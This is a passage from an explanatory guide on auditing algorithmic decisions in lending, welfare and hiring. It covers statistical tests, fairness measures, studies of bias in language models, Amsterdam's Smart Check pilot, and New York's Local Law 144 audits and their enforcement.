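An auditor can use noisy totals to establish that a gap exists, but usually not to explain it. If the lender splits the totals by score band, the auditor could also see that the gap arises among applicants who score between 40 and 60. But the auditor couldn't tell from the totals whether officers refused people in group B because of missing documents, whether two applicants with nearly identical finances got different answers, or whether recorded incomes were correct.

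Each follow-up question also weakens privacy protection. If the lender releases one table at a budget of 0.5 and then another about the same people at 0.5, the combined budget is 1, so an auditor who sees an odd result can't keep asking for new tables indefinitely. The problem is worst for small groups, such as older women in group B, because noise distorts their totals the most. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that auditors need at least several hundred people in each group even when the data are good.

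The lender also calculates the totals, so it could leave out inconvenient cases. The auditor should check the totals against payment and mailing records, as with the logs.

*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), the same researchers' summary of their study, recommends publishing totals as a minimum and giving auditors access to complete individual records in a secure environment. The Dutch institute worked in much this way, and the lender could too, with names replaced by codes. The lender's own staff could run the auditor's program on ethnic origin and other data under Article 4a.

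The GDPR's principle of data minimisation does not rule this out. It limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, but also requires the data to be adequate for that purpose. A sample of 500 records may protect privacy well, but it is inadequate if auditors using it have a one-in-four chance of identifying the wrong group as disadvantaged.

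## Running the tests and reading the numbers

The auditor now has the logs, the records of past decisions, access to the model and a set of criteria fixed in advance. The order of the tests matters because later tests use data that earlier ones check. If the logged scores are wrong, for example, comparing the two groups' scores is pointless.

| Step | What the lender's auditor does |
|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce decisions | Reruns a random sample of applications through the model version in use at the time |
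| 2. Check inputs | Compares recorded incomes and debts with payslips and credit files |
| 3. Measure accuracy | Compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did |
| 4. Compare groups | Calculates approval rates and error rates for each group |
| 5. Change one input | Alters one detail of an application and resubmits it |
| 6. Check stability | Repeats the tests for different months and model versions |
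| 7. Test the reviewer | Measures whether officers notice wrong scores |

### Reproducing decisions and checking inputs

When a rerun's score differs from the logged score, the auditor should find out why before going on. A difference of 0.1 from rounding is harmless unless it moves someone across a cut-off. A wrong version number is more serious, because the auditor no longer knows which model made the decisions in the dataset.

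A score can be reproducible even when its inputs are wrong. The audit plan requires recorded income to match the supporting documents in at least 97% of sampled files. Suppose the auditor checks 210 files and 10 don't match, for a match rate of 95.2%. The 95% confidence interval for all the lender's files runs from about 91.5% to 97.4%. The report should say that the sample missed the standard but that the lender as a whole may have met it. The auditor should also note whether each income was understated, which lowers the person's score, or overstated, which raises it.

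### Measuring accuracy when refused applicants get no loan

For approved applicants, the auditor can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. In the earlier sample of 1,000 applicants, the lender approved 570, and 50 of them (8.8%) defaulted. A model is calibrated if its predicted default rates match the actual ones. The auditor should check calibration in each score band and each group, because a model can be right on average while overestimating one group's risk and underestimating another's.

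The lender never learns whether the other 430 would have repaid, a problem researchers call selective labels. It can affect most of a lender's records. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, a US online lender, on 53,367 loans issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications rejected that year. Repayment is unknown for the rejected applications, which make up 86% of the total. The problem doesn't affect approval rates, since the lender knows whom it approved, but it does affect most error rates.

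Testing a model only on approved applicants makes it look better than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) provides unusually good evidence of this. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way.

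An auditor without such a sample can still calculate limits. The table shows the lender's false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants it refused, under different assumptions about the 430.

| Assumption | Creditworthy people refused | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 430 would have repaid | 0 | 0 / 520 = 0% |
| 65% would have repaid | 280 | 280 / 800 = 35% |
| All would have repaid | 430 | 430 / 950 = 45% |

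The range from 0% to 45% is too wide to be much use, but the lender can't narrow it using only its own records. To narrow it, the lender could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 200 of them and 130 repaid, the repayment rate would be 65%, with an interval of about 58% to 72%. The false negative rate would then be between about 33% and 37%. The trial would also leave 70 people with a debt they could not repay, so the lender should keep the loans small. It could limit the trial to applicants just below the cut-off, but the result would then apply only to similar applicants.

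Credit agency files are a cheaper source. They show whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid. Those applicants aren't typical of everyone refused, though, because another lender judged them worth the risk.

Lenders also use reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of accepted ones. The method is weak because the two groups differ, often in ways the records don't show. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. It concludes that the data don't contain enough information to determine the correction made in an earlier analysis.

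Kozodoi and colleagues found that reject inference improved credit models only modestly, but that a related method made testing them much more accurate. The method randomly assigns each rejected applicant a provisional outcome, using an estimated probability of default, then calculates the model's accuracy. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Estimates of AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks bad borrowers as riskier than good ones, were typically off by 0.12 when based only on accepted applicants and by 0.01 with the new method. The result depends on the estimated probabilities being reasonable, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with higher and lower ones and report how much the answer changes.

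### How certain the 12-point gap is

The lender approved 60% of group A and 48% of group B. If the auditor has only a sample of the records, part of the gap might be due to chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records. With 150 records from group A and 50 from group B, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 50) = 0.081, or 8.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, about 16 points on either side of the 12-point difference.

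| Records (A + B) | Standard error | 95% interval | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (150 + 50) | 8.1 points | −4 to 28 | The sample is too small to show whether there is a gap |
| 1,000 (750 + 250) | 3.6 points | 5 to 19 | The lender approves group B less often, but the gap could be modest or very large |
| 20,000 (15,000 + 5,000) | 0.8 points | 10.4 to 13.6 | The gap is real, and close to 12 points |

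A company might truthfully announce that an audit of 200 records found "no statistically significant difference", even though the same data are compatible with a gap of 28 points. The auditor should write that the test was inconclusive.

With all 20,000 records, the auditor knows last year's gap exactly. The interval is still useful for judging the system, because a different 20,000 applicants of the same kind would have produced a slightly different gap. The interval accounts only for chance, not for other errors such as putting people in the wrong group.

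Choosing records carefully can help more than adding records. Suppose the auditor suspects the officers and draws 200 files only from applicants who scored between 40 and 60, with 100 from each group. The officers approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B in that band. The sample would show a gap of about 30 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 17 to 43. So 200 files, which were too few to establish anything about the lender as a whole, would be enough to show clearly that the officers' approval rates differ.

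Testing many groups raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. If an auditor compares 20 pairs of groups that the lender treats identically, on average one comparison will appear significant at the 5% level by chance. The plan should list the main comparisons in advance, and the auditor should apply a stricter standard to the others.

### What a gap in approvals or defaults leaves open

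A real gap could reflect differences in applicants' finances. Default rates among approved borrowers can differ between groups even when the lender applies the same rule to both, so a lower rate in group B doesn't prove that the lender demanded more of it. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, and judges that risk perfectly. If most accepted people in one group have a 2% risk and most in the other have an 8% risk, the second group will default about four times as often.

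In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared profits instead. If a lender sets interest rates to match risk, loans to every group should be about equally profitable, and higher profits from one group suggest that the lender overcharged it. They examined 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform arranged in 2019. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men earned 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their actual risk, women paid too much, while men and Black borrowers paid too little.

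The researchers attributed this at least partly to a poorly calibrated risk model that overstated women's risk and understated Black borrowers' risk. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built a similar model from the same inputs. They also had to infer people's race and gender from names and addresses. Their test covers only people who received loans, so a lender could refuse creditworthy applicants from one group and still pass.

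### Why fairness measures conflict

An auditor with good data on outcomes must still choose what to compare. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag applications that may contain errors. For each of two groups, 70% of flags are correct, and the software finds 60% of the applications that contain errors. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of applications with errors.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
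|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With errors | 500 | 300 |
| Errors found (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (70% correct) | 429 | 257 |
| Wrong flags | 129 | 77 |
| Without errors | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 129 / 500 = 26% | 77 / 700 = 11% |

Someone in group 1 who made no mistake is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as a similar person in group 2. The general formula is:

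false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here b is the base rate, v is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and t is the share of true cases the software finds. If two groups have the same v and t but different b, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the software makes no false positives or finds no true cases. A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by making v or t unequal.

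The formula explains the dispute over COMPAS. With ProPublica's figures for base rates, correct predictions and cases found, it gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica measured.

A criterion such as "the system must be equally accurate for both groups" is incomplete because it doesn't name a measure. The lender's plan should specify one, such as "among applicants who would repay, the groups' refusal rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points". This measure suits an audit concerned with creditworthy people being refused loans. An auditor concerned about people taking on debts they can't repay would compare the groups' approval rates among applicants who would default.

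Measures can also conflict with the law. Coots and colleagues showed that adding race and gender to the risk model would correct its calibration, but US lending law forbids lenders from using them this way.

### Changing one input and checking stability

To test whether postcode affects the score, the auditor can take 1,000 real applications, change only the postcode and submit them again. A conventional scoring model gives the same application the same score every time, so any difference comes from the postcode. The auditor should avoid impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history, because the model's response to them reveals little about real applicants.

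Economists developed a similar method to test employers, by sending pairs of fictitious applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to 14 language models. Each model decided whether to interview each candidate in 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. It chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points. The confidence interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, far narrower than an ordinary comparison of approval rates would give, because the two candidates in each pair had the same qualifications.

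A test that changes only the name on a résumé can miss the effect of other signs of a person's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised résumés that still mentioned languages and hobbies. Résumés whose details suggested Chinese or white men did better than those whose details suggested Malay or Indian women.

The auditor then checks whether the results hold over time. If the lender resubmits the same 200 old applications every month, a changed score shows that someone has altered the model or the code that prepares its data. Changes in the approval gap are harder to interpret. In a typical month about 1,250 people from group A and 417 from group B apply, so chance alone could move a 12-point gap to between about 6 and 18 points. A rise to 16 points in one month is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but six months in a row at 16 would be strong evidence.

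### Testing the human reviewer

Companies often cite human review as a safeguard. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which confirm that a reviewer exists, with experiments that measure whether the reviewer notices and corrects wrong outputs. The AI Act's rules on human oversight could lead to either kind of test.

The override rate is the share of cases in which staff depart from the software's recommendation. It is easy to calculate but ambiguous. If staff override 2% of recommendations, the software may be excellent, or the staff may approve whatever it suggests. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the second situation "fictional human oversight" and recommends examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

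Seeded errors help to tell the two situations apart. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of prohibited items into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The lender's auditor could prepare 40 fictional files with plainly wrong scores, for example because the model read an income of 34,800 as 3,480. The auditor would add these to the officers' normal work, along with 40 fictional files with correct scores. If officers corrected 14 of the 40 wrong scores, they would have caught 35%, with an interval of about 20% to 50%. The files with correct scores are needed because an officer who overrides every score would also catch every error.

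The same approach can test whether the officers treat the groups differently. The auditor writes two versions of each fictional file, identical except for details that suggest group A or group B, and gives them to different officers. If officers still approve about 50% of one version and 20% of the other, those details are affecting their decisions. If the gap disappears, something else in the real files, such as missing documents, is a more likely cause.

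Evidence on reviewers is mixed. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose candidates of different races equally often without AI, but followed a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites another in which about 60% of participants did not recognise that a hiring algorithm was biased, even when the researchers prompted them to look for bias.

However, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters improved the gender balance of an AI tool's recommendations. On a scale where higher scores mean better balance, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. The candidates recruiters found without recommendations scored 0.813, and the score was highest when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for themselves. Results this different are a good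 reason to test the lender's own officers instead of relying on studies of other people.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam's city government tested a welfare model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most organisations do, but a live pilot still produced unexpected results. Smart Check flagged applications for investigators, who could then demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes an investigation of the model by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper *Trouw* and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the journalists the model and its code, ran their tests on the real records and sent them the totals.

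The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. In 2022 the city ran it on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for applicants. Lighthouse Reports published results for the original model on four measures of fairness:

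| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of people without a problem whom the model flagged | 26% | 44% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the other. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. It gave applicants with non-Western nationality less weight if investigators had found a problem and more weight if they had not, and did the reverse for applicants with Western nationality.

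| | Original model, before launch | Reweighted model, before launch | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch people 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | About equal | Dutch people more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Gender | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged | The city did not try to correct this | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Usefulness | | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | More investigations, and no better than caseworkers at finding problems |

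Before the pilot, the city stated in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, and the city ended the project in November of that year. It estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

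The earlier tests missed some of these problems because their data differed from normal applications. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was probably too low for the pilot, a problem that raising it could have fixed. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city also hadn't checked whether the model treated parents differently, and the journalists found that reweighting had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

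Chance may have contributed too. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 18% of the men and 22% of the women. Women would be 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but the confidence interval for the 4-point gap would run from about 0 to 8 points. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. He told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, which is a fair conclusion from a sample that size.

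Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers, unlike the original model, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to relying on them. If an auditor reports only the software's faults, readers can't judge whether the caseworkers are any better.

The city also failed part of the first test. When it reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not recreate the original split of its data into training and test sets, and some results differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain.

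### When a language model decides

Unlike a conventional scoring model, a language model may give different answers to the same application, so an auditor has to measure how much its answers vary before interpreting any other test.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent the same 70 requests to 14 commercial services five times on each of two days. The models judged whether documents about medical devices met a requirement. Twelve of the 14 services changed at least one verdict, even though Suzuki used the most repeatable settings each service accepted. On a single day, one service gave inconsistent verdicts on 18 of the 70 requests. These were judgements about documents, so the rates for decisions about people could be higher or lower.

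This variation affects the paired tests. If a model changes its answer on 3% of applications when they are resubmitted unchanged, a 3% change after an auditor swaps the names is not by itself evidence of bias. The auditor should check whether the changes favour one group. In the GPT-3.5-turbo test, random variation alone would have favoured each group in about 698 of the 1,396 pairs with different answers. The actual split was 953 to 443, which is strong evidence of bias.

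In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) used language models to rewrite US consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved money, another remedy or nothing. The share of complaints awarded money differed by at most half a percentage point between the groups' styles. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. If this happened 4% of the time with a lender's system, about 800 of its 20,000 applicants a year would have received a different answer had they worded their application differently. An auditor who compared only the groups would miss these differences.

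Some rewrites may have altered the facts. Two other language models checked a sample and found important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of rewrites, but decisions also varied among rewrites that neither model flagged. Priest tried converting every complaint to one standard style before the decision. This nearly eliminated one system's gaps by education and class, but reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more consistent.

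*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The study found little or no bias linked to names. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did, and when a model compared two candidates, its choice depended on which résumé came first. An auditor should therefore ask the question in exactly the form the company uses and, if the model compares candidates, repeat each comparison with the résumés in the opposite order.

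In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no reliable bias linked to names in five models' decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured. To check that their test could detect bias, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 ranking positions, they measured 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish a disparity of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who finds no bias should report the smallest bias the test could have detected.

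The models also usually recognised obvious tests, such as four identical applications under different names, and ranked all the candidates equally. When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed in candidates of varying quality, the models rarely recognised that they were being tested for bias. The lender's auditor should likewise use realistic applications, because a model might treat real applicants differently from obvious test cases.

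Updating a model can reverse an earlier finding. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates, its successor GPT-4o-mini favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap. A supplier may also change a service without renaming it. Suzuki found that one model, under the same name throughout, gave consistent verdicts within each day but changed one or two verdicts between days, so a one-day test would have missed the change.

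The lender should record the exact model and service it uses and rerun a fixed set of applications every month and after every announced update. It could also run a model on its own computers. In Suzuki's experiment, a model on a server configured to give repeatable results returned identical answers to all 700 requests. Repeatable answers make a model easier to audit, but they can be consistently wrong, so the lender would still need to check them against applicants' documents and repayment records.

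## Reporting the results and acting on them: the record in New York

When the tests are over, the lender's auditor has hundreds of results, from single misread incomes to a 30-point gap in the officers' approvals. The audit report must let people who weren't there judge how far to trust each result and decide what to do about it. Some readers should see less than others, and a company can easily weaken the public version. The best record of what happens in practice comes from New York City, where a hiring law has required employers to publish audit summaries since 2023.

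### What a full report contains

| Part | Content of the lender's report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model 3.2 and one year's applications; three links tested, six untested | Readers take a finding about one link as approval of the whole system |
| Criteria | Each standard, its source and the date the auditor fixed it | The auditor could have chosen a threshold after seeing the results |
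| Access | Granted: logs, all 20,000 decisions, queries with scores. Refused: 11 of the developer's 14 test reports | "No fault found" could mean that the auditor couldn't look |
| Methods | How the auditor drew the 210 files, and the code for each calculation | Nobody can repeat the work |
| Findings | A numbered list, ranked by severity | Managers fix what is easy and leave what is serious |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, missing data and the smallest bias the tests could detect | An inconclusive test looks like a pass |
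| Response | What the lender accepts, what it will do, who will do it and by when | Nobody can later check whether the lender kept its word |

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the New York summaries, recommends a further part on governance. It would name the company's contacts and the people who reviewed the results, and explain how the company makes decisions about bias. At the lender, this part might show that only the head of lending, who supervises the officers, had read the finding about them.

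The auditor can rate severity with the three factors used to rank the lender's systems (harm, number of people and difficulty of reversal). Certainty needs a separate column. Here are four possible findings:

| No. | Finding | Criterion | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At scores from 40 to 60, officers approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B | A gap of at most 5 points at the same score | High | High, because the auditor had every decision |
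| 2 | In 11 of 20 appeals, the officer who had refused the loan also decided the appeal | A different officer decides | Medium | Moderate; the true share could be 34% to 74% |
| 3 | Recorded income matched the documents in 200 of 210 files (95.2%) | At least 97% | Medium | Low; the lender as a whole may have met the standard |
| 4 | Among approved borrowers, those with better scores repaid more often, in both groups | The same | No fault found | Moderate; nobody knows how refused applicants would have repaid |

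If the auditor merged severity and certainty into one rating, finding 3 might be rated "low" and drop off the list, even though a wrong income figure can lead to someone being denied a loan. The finding needs more testing before anyone decides whether to fix the problem or dismiss it.

The lender should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, perhaps within two weeks, and the auditor should record every change the lender requests. The lender may also dispute a finding but should not be able to delete it. If the lender replies, for example, that group B's applications more often lacked documents, the auditor can check the files and print both the reply and the result.

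### Versions for management, the regulator and the public

Managers need enough detail to fix the problems, including case numbers and the names of the officers who made each decision. A regulator needs to check the auditor as well as the lender. The public needs the conclusions, but publishing applicants' debts would harm the people the audit is supposed to protect.

| Reader | What this version includes | What the auditor leaves out |
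|---|---|---|
| Management | Every finding, with the cases behind it | Names of staff who spoke in confidence |
| Regulator | The same findings, plus the contract, the sampling code, coded records and a list of refused requests | Little, since the regulator has its own duty of secrecy |
| Public | Findings, counts, limits and the lender's response, in plain language | Personal data, genuine trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters |

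The public version can be much shorter, but it must still state the scope, the untested links, the criteria, who chose and paid the auditor, and any refusal of access. It must also give the number of people behind each percentage, because a selection rate of 40% could describe two people out of five or 2,000 out of 5,000. If a group is so small that its figures would identify someone, the auditor can withhold them and note the omission.

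Keeping the full report's finding numbers in the public summary is an easy safeguard, because readers who see only findings 2, 3 and 4 will ask about finding 1. The auditor should also write the summary or confirm in writing that it leaves out no serious finding, because a company that summarises its own audit can choose which results to mention.

### What New York's law requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and CIO Dive reported that enforcement would begin on 5 July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers and employment agencies use for hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

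An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor conduct a "bias audit" every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. According to DLA Piper, the employer has to explain in the notice that candidates can request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

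The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio (its rate divided by the highest group's rate), by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Several of these rules limit what a reader can learn:

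| Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Employers judge whether the law covers their tool | An employer can decide that it needs no audit |
| The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity | It can miss bias by age, disability or pregnancy |
| For scores, the auditor uses the median as the cut-off | The ratio at the employer's real cut-off may differ |
| The auditor may leave out groups that make up under 2% of the data | The smallest groups often have no result |
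| The auditor may pool data from several employers | One employer's record may hardly affect the result |
| The auditor may use "test data" if real data are insufficient | The figures may not describe real applicants |
| The law sets no minimum ratio | An employer can publish a ratio of 0.20 and comply |

An impact ratio based on how many men and women score above the median can hide a large difference in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, who are 15 men and 5 women, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio of those rates is 0.33. The published ratio would still be 1.00, which is correct but almost useless to a woman applying for the job.

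Pooling employers' data can hide one employer's low ratio in the same way. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 men and 100 women. Nine select half of each group, while the tenth selects 50 men and 25 women. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, a ratio of 0.95. The tenth employer can post this ratio even though its own is 0.50.

### What the published audits contained

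Gerchick and colleagues searched for these summaries for more than a year and saved copies. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of a tool for a particular job. Eleven firms had conducted the audits, which covered tools from 22 vendors. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public list that the researchers knew of. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous one, erasing the old one. One report disappeared before the researchers could save it properly.

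They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because some of that software may fall outside it. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or decided that it didn't apply.

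Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in US agencies' "four-fifths rule". All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's.

The 53% figure is easy to misread in either direction. An audit can report up to 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their 14 combinations), so one low ratio may be due to chance in a small group. But employers with bad results had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them, and if they did, the sample leaves out their tools.

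The researchers found other problems in the audits:

- **Artificial data.** Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data and 9% didn't identify the type of data. In some test data, the auditor had given imaginary applicants random scores. About half of each group will then score above the median whatever the real tool does, so the ratios come out close to 1.
- **Repeated results.** Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers appeared to contain some of the same results for tools made by HireVue. Pooling could explain this, but readers couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading.
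- **Impossible ratios.** Under the law's definition, no ratio should exceed 1. In 54% of the audits at least one did, because auditors had chosen the comparison group differently.
- **Missing details.** The researchers couldn't find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of the audits, or the job it was for in 62%.

The most common omission was applicants' race or sex, which the auditor did not know for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In several audits, those applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to calculate how much those people could change the results.

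### Bounds for missing data

Gerchick and colleagues calculated that difference. Suppose an auditor knows of n applicants in a group, of whom the tool selected s, and x more applicants didn't state their group. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool selected none of them and highest when it selected all of them:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

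Dividing both limits by the highest group's rate gives the limits for the impact ratio. Take 200 women, of whom the tool selected 80, a rate of 0.40. If the highest group's rate is 0.50, the reported impact ratio is 0.80. Now add 50 applicants of unknown sex. The lowest possible rate for women is 80 / 250 = 0.32, and the highest is 130 / 250 = 0.52. The ratio could therefore lie anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. (Above 1, women would themselves be the most selected group.)

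The limits depend on what the auditor assumes about the 50 people:

| Assumption | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 are women | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.64 to 1.04 |
| 25 are women, the same share as among known applicants | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| Any number are women, and the tool selected 20 of the 50 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.70 to 0.91 |

The last row uses the fact that the employer knows whom the tool selected, even if it doesn't know their sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for people of unknown sex or race, partly because this may narrow the limits. But all three rows assume that the highest group's rate stays at 0.50. If that group is 200 men, of whom the tool selected 100, and the 20 selected people of unknown sex were also men, the men's rate would rise to 120 / 220 = 0.55. If the 30 rejected people of unknown sex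 were also women, the ratio would fall to 0.64 again. An auditor who publishes limits should therefore state every assumption behind them.

Among audits that reported the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question. When the researchers instead assumed those applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

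Both figures count what could be true in the worst case, after the mix of groups is settled, not the share of tools that discriminate. The 70% figure is too pessimistic overall, because the same unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. The researchers' review of other work suggests that the convenient assumption behind the 28% figure is unlikely to hold, because people who expect discrimination, for example, may be less willing to state their race. The figures do show that many published ratios above 0.8 are weaker evidence than they look.

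### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its head at the time told the city council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the city had given it no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had received few complaints and took an "education-first approach".

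The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits state and local government, examined this work and published its conclusions in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the office called the enforcement system "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

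Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business. One company may account for several of the 17, so the figures don't mean that half the companies broke the law. The comparison also leaves out employers that published nothing, since all 32 had published something.

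The Comptroller's auditors also called the city's 311 line with test complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had a formal procedure for checking audits and could consult the city's technology office, but it had largely used neither.

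The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. This is a weak defence, because a department that misses most telephone complaints can't infer much from how few it receives. Applicants are also badly placed to complain, because they may not know that a tool rejected them, especially if the employer broke the law by sending no notice.

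The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check that employers repeat their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of looking for violations that don't rely on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors had found.

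Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), written in April, describes actions over delivery workers' pay, employment agencies and hidden fees, but none under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and an early focus that included algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

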